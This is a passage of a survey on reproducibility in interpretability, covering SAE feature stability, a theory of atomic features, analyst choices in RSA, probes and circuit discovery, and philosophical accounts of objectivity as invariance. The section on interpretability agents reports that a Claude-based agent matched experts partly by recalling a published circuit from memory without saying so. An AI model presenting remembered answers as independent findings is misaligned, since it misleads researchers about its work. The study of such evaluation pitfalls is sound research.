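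Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features of GPT-2 SAEs were less likely to recur across runs than randomly chosen ones. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause is a few very large activations, which put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction with one feature, or with several that each point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions, and the set of features differs between runs.

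The plane example shows why TopK SAEs are prone to this. To reach the point at distance 1 and angle 0, the first dictionary needs one activation of 1, while the second needs two, at 60 and 300 degrees. TopK does not penalize the extra activation, as long as k allows it, but an L1 penalty is twice as large for the second dictionary. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

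Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the match rate of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%, but the rate for whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%. The enormous activations therefore explain why the top-ranked features are so unreliable, but not why so many ordinary features fail to recur. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more reproducible, which agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues may not have seen the unreliability of the top-ranked features because they normalised the activations first, which can weaken the effect.

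### A theory of atomic features

Neither study shows whether there is a correct set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that there is one if a network's representations have a certain form. They assume that

f(x) = A z(x),

where the columns of A are M fixed directions and z(x) is a list of M activations, none of them negative and at most K of them above zero. Each column is an "atom". The theorem needs two further assumptions:

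- For some positive constant γ, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different sets of activations then never produce the same representation, because their difference is such a list.
- For any K atoms, there are inputs that activate exactly those K, in such varied proportions that the activations don't fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Suppose another dictionary meets the first condition, with its own limit on active features, and also reproduces f exactly. If it has fewer than M features, its limit must be at least 2K. Whatever its size, its limit cannot be below K. If it has M features and a limit of K, it must be A, up to the order of the columns.

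Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save effort by using one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need that word and a second one meaning "without the pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

The assumptions exclude both earlier examples. In the plane, the three directions of either dictionary add to zero, so the list (1, 1, 1) gives ‖Av‖ = 0 and violates the first condition. The nine-feature dictionary of coloured shapes works only if every blue square contains "blue" and "square" in the same proportion. If the proportions vary, as the second condition requires, one fixed direction can't reproduce them all. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Leask and colleagues and of Gerasimov and colleagues. It shows what would have to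 be true of a network for their examples not to arise. The second condition is very demanding, since real texts never contain every possible combination of topics.

Because no one knows A for a real network, Peng and colleagues derive predictions that they can test without it. Their "recovery principle" concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m features whose error is close to the lowest possible will approximately recover every atom with

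pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant. This requires a suitable limit on active features and data in which no atom always accompanies another. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, for instance, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees 10 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than that.

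Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the features matched across collections. When they fitted principal components to the same collections, most comparisons had no matches and none had more than 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement.

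The third test was about features that seem to split as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, it was replaced by separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and in the largest it reappeared alongside them. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the medium-sized ones also had the "a" feature. They suggest that splitting mainly results from too strict a limit on the number of active features. The same explanation could apply to the SAEs of Leask and colleagues, where the average number of active features stayed between 42 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features.

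### What the instability case still explains better

The share of features that recur depends strongly on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) trained five small SAEs, with 15 features each, on sentences from a reasoning model. The table compares runs that differ only in the SAE's seed.

| SAEs | Features | Share with a match | Number with a match |
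|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (Venhoff and colleagues) | 15 | 93.3% | 14 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Peng and colleagues) | 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Peng and colleagues) | 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Peng and colleagues) | 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |
| Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% | about 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,072 | 30% | about 39,000 |

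Both sides can cite these figures. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling share of matching features that SAEs diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues can point to the number of matching features, which rises with size in their own experiments, as it should if each larger dictionary recovers more atoms. The Llama and Pythia figures come from other networks and a stricter rule, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. But even at the same size, nearly half of the features in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 are missing from a second run. The atomic theory allows for this, because its guarantee covers only the common atoms. It doesn't predict which features will fill the remaining places in the two runs, or that many of these will look meaningful.

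More training makes SAE features recur more often across runs, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million word pieces. Only 2% of features strictly matched those of the large run after 5 million word pieces, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction was almost as good even with the smallest amount. Differences in training may also partly explain why *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a match rate of 1.1% to 3.9% between seeds. But when Gerasimov and colleagues continued training to 10 billion word pieces, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

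Raising k, the limit on active features, did not make features more stable in GPT-2 either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. If too strict a limit caused the instability, the share should have risen. Peng and colleagues could reply that these values of k were already too high for the dictionaries, but they would need an independent way to determine the right value.

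The training penalty matters even more. On the same GPT-2 layer and with about the same number of active features, 81% of features in ReLU SAEs were stable and almost none were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% in TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, however, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model, and the share of live features that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. Around 90% of the features died, so the penalty may have worked mainly by shrinking the dictionary, as Jedryszek and Crook suspect.

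As with weight decay in linear autoencoders, the agreement is real and useful, but some of it comes from the penalty rather than the network. A different penalty might produce equally good agreement on different features.

### Other seeds and other architectures

The SAE match rates so far all compare dictionaries trained on the same network. They measure how much an analyst's result depends on the SAE's seed, not whether a second network would have the same features.

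Gurnee and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of neurons recur across networks trained from different seeds, which is still the best evidence on what recurs when the network's seed changes. Experiments on SAE features have mostly kept the network fixed. A direct test would be to train SAEs on several networks that differ only in their seeds, such as the Pythia models of van der Wal and colleagues, and match features by the inputs that activate them. It would also need a second SAE on each network to measure how many features recur within one network. If only half do, a match rate of 40% between two networks would be close to the most one could expect.

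There is some direct evidence that features recur between architectures. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries of their two embedding models. Feature directions have 3,072 coordinates in one model and 4,096 in the other, so their cosine similarity is undefined, and the comparison used correlations between the features' activations over 89 million texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8%) had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one of at least 0.5. The pairs include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and plants of the genus *Astragalus*. Two unrelated dictionaries would be very unlikely to agree on topics that narrow. Still, most features had no close partner, and without the match rate between two Gemini dictionaries of this size, it is unclear how many of the failures are due to the SAEs rather than to differences between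 the models.

Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share the list of activations z(x) and differ only in their directions A. This is close to the linear model of Bangachev and colleagues, and either could explain the matches. But 79% of the features had no partner even at the lower threshold, and neither model explains this unless many of those features are mixtures of atoms or the two networks have learned different atoms.

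Another approach, the crosscoder, trains one dictionary for several models at once. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it, a crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for an input but a separate direction in every model. The lengths of these directions indicate how much each model uses the feature. Equal lengths mean the models share it, and a length of zero means a model doesn't use it. Crosscoders tend to overcount shared features because the training objective rewards sharing. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), features that belong strictly to one model almost never occur in a standard crosscoder. To correct this, the paper reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

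*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single SAE with 32,768 features on four language models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) after mapping their representations into a common space. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained in those four and 11% in OLMo, a fifth model it wasn't trained on. One SAE can therefore describe several architectures fairly well. But the maps had already aligned the models' representations, so the result doesn't show that SAEs trained on each model separately would have found the same features.

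## How findings depend on the analyst's choices

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can differ just because the analyst used different random seeds. An analyst's findings about a fixed network also depend on which inputs they compare, which tool they use to extract information from a representation, and which hypothesis they test. The analyst still has to make these choices, whatever invariances the similarity measure has.

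### Which inputs to compare

Adding one distant input to the four-point pair raised its CKA from 0.47 to more than 0.999. The choice of how to group the inputs can matter just as much. In studies of categories, such as vowels or kinds of object, analysts usually average the inputs in each category and compute distances between the averages. For the four-point pair, the RSA score can be the highest or the lowest possible, depending on the grouping.

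| Categories | RSA between the two representations |
|---|---|
| a, b, c and d separately | 0.5 |
| b and c averaged, a, d | 1 |
| a and b averaged, c, d | −1 |

If the analyst averages points b and c, the average lies halfway between a and d in both representations, so the distances among the three resulting points have the same order in both. If the analyst averages a and b instead, the distance from c to d is the largest of the three in the first representation and the smallest in the second.

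Khaous and Wisniewski measured such effects in speech models. They use "condition set" to mean the inputs in a comparison and how those inputs are grouped. To tell whether a choice made a result wrong or just different, they needed a case with a known answer. They used vowels, because the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position in a plane and can be measured without the models under study. They then used RSA to compare this layout with 27 representations of the same recordings, in 15 languages with 5 to 28 vowel categories each.

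| Representations | Median RSA with the vowel layout |
|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| Spectral descriptions of the sound, with no learning | 0.854 |
| Audio compression networks | 0.842 |
| Untrained networks | 0.502 |
| A model trained on images | 0.330 |

The trained models score about 0.05 higher than the spectral descriptions, which is roughly a tenth of the distance between untrained networks and a perfect score. To test how much this lead depends on the choice of vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski compared one speech model with one spectral description on 500 random sets of five English vowels. The average gap was 0.0545, but the gaps from two random sets differed by 0.146 on average. One analyst could easily find the speech model well ahead while another, using different vowels, found it behind.

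The average gap hardly changed with the number of vowels, staying between 0.054 and 0.059 from five vowels to all 28. The gap varied less between larger sets, with a standard deviation of 0.023 for sets of 20 compared with 0.144 for sets of five, partly because any two sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share at least 12. Restricting the five-vowel sets to those about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the variation by only a fifth. Four statistics describing how a set covers the vowel space explained only 10% of the variation in the gap, so readers need a paper to list its categories before they can judge the result.

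Khaous and Wisniewski separate a choice's common effect, the average shift in scores across systems, from its differential effect, the variation in that shift between systems. Only the differential effect can change a comparison, so a choice that shifts every score equally is harmless. English vowels can defensibly be divided into 28 categories or merged into 12 broader ones, and merging them had both effects. Scores rose by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

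Analysts also choose which recordings of a vowel to include, and they often discard very short ones. In Polish, raising the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank the gap from −0.047, in favor of the spectral description, to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the filter would change the gap most in languages where it most distorted the mix of vowels. But the correlation between the change and the distortion was only 0.12 across the 15 languages, so the only reliable check is to repeat the analysis with several thresholds.

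Model rankings were more stable than the gaps between models. Rankings of the 27 representations based on two random sets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.93. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlation was 0.84, still higher than the 0.64 between RSA and Procrustes rankings. With only five vowels, the number Spanish has in this dataset, the correlation fell to 0.31.

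Rankings of languages by the speech model's lead changed substantially with the analyst's choices. Rankings at the lowest and highest length thresholds correlated at about 0.5, as did rankings from two distance formulas. With only 15 languages, these estimates are very uncertain (the first could lie anywhere from −0.07 to 0.88), which is also a reason not to trust such a ranking. The evidence on which vowels to compare comes only from English.

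The choice of inputs also affects findings in brain research. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) found two processing routes in the brains of people looking at photographs, one for the layout of scenes and one for people and animals. The same brain areas stood out with two other sets of images, but the full two-route pattern appeared only with images rich in scenes and social content.

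### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict a property of the input from a representation, such as a word's part of speech from its vector. High accuracy may mean that the representation encodes parts of speech, or that the probe learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Accuracy therefore depends on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can learn.

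Hewitt and Liang estimate this effect with a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. For example, "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. These random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

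| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but much of the largest one's accuracy could come from memorising words. Correcting for memorisation can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

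*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 94% accuracy on parts of speech and 74% on a control task. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their labels easy to look up.

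Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). These tasks give a rough idea of how much a probe could have memorised, but the result still depends on the probe. A claim such as "this layer encodes parts of speech" is therefore incomplete without the type of probe and the amount of training data, just as a similarity score is incomplete without its invariance class. Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

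### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour, and the algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

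They first tested every subset of the network's units and connections that linked the inputs to the output, removing everything else and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR. Of these circuits, 85 did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the unit's activation. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

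Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. To test whether some units store "A or B", an analyst runs the network on A = 1, B = 0 and replaces those units' activations with the ones they have for A = 0, B = 0. If the units do store "A or B", the output should change from 1 to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. The team tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

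Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, which fits the idea that demanding tasks leave less freedom. In a network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

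These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, which leaves few opportunities to rule out an explanation. Two algorithms that both pass the causal test are more troubling, because they are conflicting descriptions of the network's intermediate steps.

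### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Testing units one group at a time fails if the network spreads a variable across many units. Researchers therefore first train an invertible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into a code with one block for each variable in the algorithm. They swap a block between two inputs, convert the code back into activations and run the rest of the network. If the outputs always match the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

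Like a probe, an alignment map has a capacity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if that capacity is unlimited, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the map can recover the network's input from its activations, compute the algorithm's values from that input, and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the required output.

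Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, even when the weights were still random.

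The maps worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorised the training examples. But they failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Testing on sufficiently different inputs can therefore expose some false matches.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to restrict the alignment maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match with the 410-million-weight model improved during training along with the model's own performance, whereas with their most flexible map the match was nearly perfect from the start. This makes rotations look more informative, but they say they can't formally justify preferring them. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly.

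At the last hidden layer, linear identifiability implies that two models pass or fail the linear alignment test together if they make the same predictions and satisfy the diversity condition. An invertible linear map A then takes the second model's representations to the first's, so if a linear alignment map φ works for the first model, φA works for the second. This isn't guaranteed if φ must be a rotation, because φA may stretch the space. The argument also doesn't apply to inner layers.

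Méloux and colleagues discuss setting stricter requirements for explanations. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest also requiring reasons for leaving out the rest of the network, and combining several kinds of evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, the ability to unify separate observations, and success on data that nobody had when the explanation was formed. The analyst still has to choose and weigh these criteria. Even simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a short program, and these can rank explanations differently.

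Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that every model has a single ideal explanation, contained in its internal computation. An explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This would exclude many explanations that match only the model's outputs. But comparing an algorithm's variables with activations requires a map between them, which again raises the question of which maps to allow.

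Another option is to accept that several explanations fit and claim only what they have in common. In the XOR network, for example, the explanations share the function from inputs to output but differ in the steps between. Such a claim is invariant across the class of adequate explanations, just as distance is invariant under rotation. The class is hard to find, however, because nobody can list every circuit in a large model. As a practical substitute, Mahale (2026) proposes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that researchers list the settings a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with each, and publish the share of results that support the claim.

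### When several analysts study the same network

Mahale applied this procedure to the small version of GPT-2 and the same kind of sentence about giving, to test whether circuits could serve as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Each "analyst" was a combination of settings from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was.

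Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41% of the total) was that a large circuit concentrated in early layers was responsible for the behaviour. The next most common (28%) was that a small circuit in late layers was responsible. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. The most influential setting was the measure of a circuit's performance, but even when two combinations used the same measure, their claims differed 59% of the time.

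Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right name only about half the time. A careful analyst would probably reject them, so the 73% figure likely overstates how often careful analysts would disagree.

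In Mahale's experiment, agreement between circuits on which sentences they got right was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Even large circuits with about 95% accuracy tended to make errors on different sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), whom Mahale cites, found instead that different circuits did the same job when the inputs varied, in which case the differences could be harmless.

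Human teams disagree as well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects, and concluded that they represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both papers missed much of the networks' internal structure, and offers an account that unifies them. It tested this account by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' accuracy. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit the new account either.

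Khaous and Wisniewski describe a brain imaging study in which seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and they reported different results.

AI agents make it easier to repeat an interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that human experts had already explained. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component did. Its descriptions often matched the experts', and some of the mismatches exposed weaknesses in the published accounts. One study had labelled a component of a Pythia model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word piece just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 ordinary texts, the preceding word piece received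 the most attention only 42% of the time.

The matches were less informative than they seemed, because the agent was not an independent second analyst of one of the circuits. When asked about that circuit, Claude listed its components and their functions from memory, without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis. Memory can't explain all of the agent's performance, which fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with noise.

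Haklay and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this test, the experts' groupings of components scored better than random groupings in all five circuits, and usually better than the agent's average grouping.

Other studies compare the answers of several AI models. *DECODE* (2026) has three language models describe the same features of Gemma 2 and scores how closely the descriptions agree. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models classified each of 186 published claims as being about a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened otherwise. The models agreed only moderately, although they all had the same instructions and examples.

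### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between analysts is good evidence that they are right only if their errors are independent, and analysts who share a tool share its errors. If the software for measuring vowels made a consistent octave error, reporting 600 hertz for a resonance at 300, everyone who used it would judge the "ee" in "see" to have roughly the same vowel height as the "e" in "bed". They would all give a lower score to a model that represents the vowel correctly. Measuring the resonance another way could reveal the mistake, but adding more analysts with the same software wouldn't.

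Khaous and Wisniewski found a case of this kind in their own work. Two of their tables gave different scores for the image model, 0.3280 and 0.3298. They traced the difference to the number of digits the computer had stored. Some distances in that model were around a millionth, so at the lower precision rounding errors determined their order, and RSA uses only that order. In one layer of one model, the same error had changed a score from 0.891 to 0.794. Recomputing both tables at the lower precision would have made the scores match, but both would have been wrong.

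## Philosophical accounts of objectivity as invariance

Agreement between analysts doesn't by itself make a finding objective. Since the late nineteenth century, many philosophers and physicists have argued that observers can share only structure, the relations between things rather than the things' own qualities. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this ideal structural objectivity. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) quotes their summary from *Objectivity* (2007) that for structuralists, objectivity had "nothing to do with images, made or mental".

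Scientists have followed other ideals too. Eighteenth-century botanical artists drew one idealised plant to represent a whole species, which Daston and Galison call truth-to-nature. Many nineteenth-century scientists preferred photographs and automatic recordings, hoping to keep their own judgment out of the result (mechanical objectivity). A complete printout of a network's activations would satisfy the mechanical ideal. To satisfy the structural ideal, a researcher would instead report something like the number of independent directions the activations span, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

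### Poincaré's argument from communication

In 1905 the mathematician Henri Poincaré argued roughly as follows:

1. An objective fact must be common to many observers, so they must be able to communicate it.
2. Nobody can communicate the pure quality of a sensation.
3. People can communicate the relations between their sensations.
4. Therefore only relations can be objective.

Suppose a cherry and a poppy give one person sensation A and a leaf gives that person sensation B, while for a second person the sensations are reversed. Both people learned to call cherries red, so they can't discover the difference by talking. But both can report that the cherry and the poppy match and that the leaf doesn't. Similarly, two networks trained with different random seeds may have vectors for the cherry that have nothing in common, yet in both networks the cherry may lie closer to the poppy than to the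 leaf.

Luty (2020), in *Sensy obiektywności* ("Senses of Objectivity"), describes Poincaré's argument as a reply to the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who held that scientists create their facts by adopting conventions. Poincaré answered that a convention is only a choice of language, and that if one can translate between two languages, something must stay the same in translation, just as it does when a message is put into code. For example, moving each letter of BOOK one place along the alphabet gives CPPL, which still has a double letter in the middle. Every other code that gives each letter its own substitute also keeps this pattern.

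Poincaré accepted that translation has limits. He imagined beings who could sense only a fluid that never interacts with ordinary matter. Their science would have nothing in common with ours, because observers must have access to some of the same things before they can share relations between those things.

The argument shows at most that everything objective is relational, not that every shared relation is objective. Poincaré added a second condition, that the relations must correspond to sensations people really have. Without it, a well-constructed novel would count as objective. All readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories can agree that Holmes lives in Baker Street. Language models trained on different collections of text would probably give the same address, but this would be evidence about the stories, not about who really lived in the street.

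### Carnap's railway map

Rudolf Carnap tried to carry out this programme in detail in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). He wanted to define every object of science by its formal relations to other objects (Pincock 2009, *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*). His example was the railway network of Eurasia, drawn on a map with no names, only dots and the lines between them. If exactly one station has eleven lines, that description picks it out, and one can then describe other stations by their connections to it. These descriptions stay correct however somebody redraws the map.

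This works only if the network isn't too symmetrical. In the four-point rectangle, for example, distances alone can't single out a. Adding the fifth input at (100, 0) breaks the symmetry. Point b is closest to it, followed by d, a and c, and the order is the same in the stretched representation. Whether an input has a structural description therefore depends on which other inputs the analyst includes.

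Carnap's basic relation was remembered similarity between experiences. He tried to use it to define qualities, such as a colour at one place in the visual field, by collecting the largest sets of experiences that are all similar to one another. Nelson Goodman objected that this can produce a quality that doesn't exist. Suppose experiences 1 and 2 share one quality, 2 and 3 share another, and 1 and 3 share a third. Each pair is similar, so Carnap's method groups all three experiences as if they shared a single quality.

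Goodman's objection also applies to numerical similarity. In the table, each coordinate stands for a quality, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| Experience | Each pair shares a different quality | All three share one quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

In both columns, every vector has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others. The two Gram matrices are therefore identical and CKA is 1, even though only the second column has a quality common to all three experiences.

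Pincock's account suggests that Carnap could respond that a person who knew only the similarities could never discover the mistake, so the fault would lie in that person's knowledge, not in the definitions. That defence is less convincing for networks, because an analyst can look at the coordinates. If the vectors came from a ReLU layer, no permitted change would turn one column into the other, and the analyst would have good reason to treat the columns as different.

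### Which transformations to admit

The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in *Symmetry* (1952) that objectivity means invariance under the group of automorphisms, the transformations of a system that preserve its basic relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Hermann Weyl* describe his analogy in which objects are points on a plane, subjects are coordinate systems, and an object's appearance to a subject is the point's coordinates in that system.

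What "this line is vertical" means depends on where the speaker is, since people in Spain and New Zealand who point straight up are pointing in nearly opposite directions. Weyl made the statement objective by saying instead that the line has the direction of gravity at a particular place, which everyone can accept wherever they are.

Weyl also distinguished the automorphisms of mathematics from those of physics. Enlarging everything is an automorphism in geometry, where a building and its scale model have the same shape, but not in physics, because atoms have a definite size. According to *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms* (2015), Weyl spoke of the automorphisms of the physical world, but he was mainly interested in how we can know things rather than in what exists. A similar distinction applies to networks. An analyst can study what stays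 the same under every invertible map, but which changes preserve a particular network's function is a matter of fact that depends on its architecture.

Robert Nozick developed the most general version in *Invariances* (2001). Lopez-Paz sets out Nozick's three familiar marks of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it doesn't depend on what they believe or want. Nozick argued that a deeper property, invariance under all admissible transformations, explains all three.

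The standard example comes from special relativity. Suppose two events are 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart for one observer. A second observer travels from the first event towards the second at 60% of the speed of light. For this observer, both events happen in the same place, 4 seconds apart. The observers disagree about both time and distance, but the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 16 for both (25 − 9 and 16 − 0).

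Nozick's definition is circular if the admissible transformations are defined as those that preserve the objective facts. Nozick replied that scientists learn together which facts are objective and which transformations are admissible. They start with apparent facts and transformations that seem admissible, then revise one or the other as they make new discoveries. Physicists once treated the time between two events as the same for all observers, but later had to change both the transformations they admitted and the quantities they considered objective.

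This is a fair description of how science proceeds, but people may still end up with different lists. For coordinate changes in a network, researchers can settle the matter by proving that the outputs stay the same. But they can't prove whether a claim about "how language models represent grammar" should also hold for models trained only on legal documents, because that depends on how general the claim is meant to be.

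### Structure in the world or in the observer

Structural objectivity is a claim about what observers can share. It is compatible with the very different accounts philosophers have given of where the shared structure comes from.

| Position | Main claim | What a relation shared by all networks would be |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic structural realism | The world has a structure that science can know, but the nature of things is unknowable | A sign of a matching relation between things in the world |
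| Ontic structural realism | Structure is what fundamentally exists | Possibly part of what is fundamentally real |
| Structural idealism | The knower imposes structure on experience | A product of shared architecture, training or human concepts |

John Worrall introduced the modern epistemic form of structural realism in 1989 to reconcile two arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least partly true. The other is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories. Worrall answered that the equations often survive when a theory is replaced. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in a mechanical ether, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory treats it as an electromagnetic wave, but both theories give the same formula for how much light a surface reflects. When light hits glass with a refractive index of 1.5 head-on, the glass reflects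 ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4%, of it.

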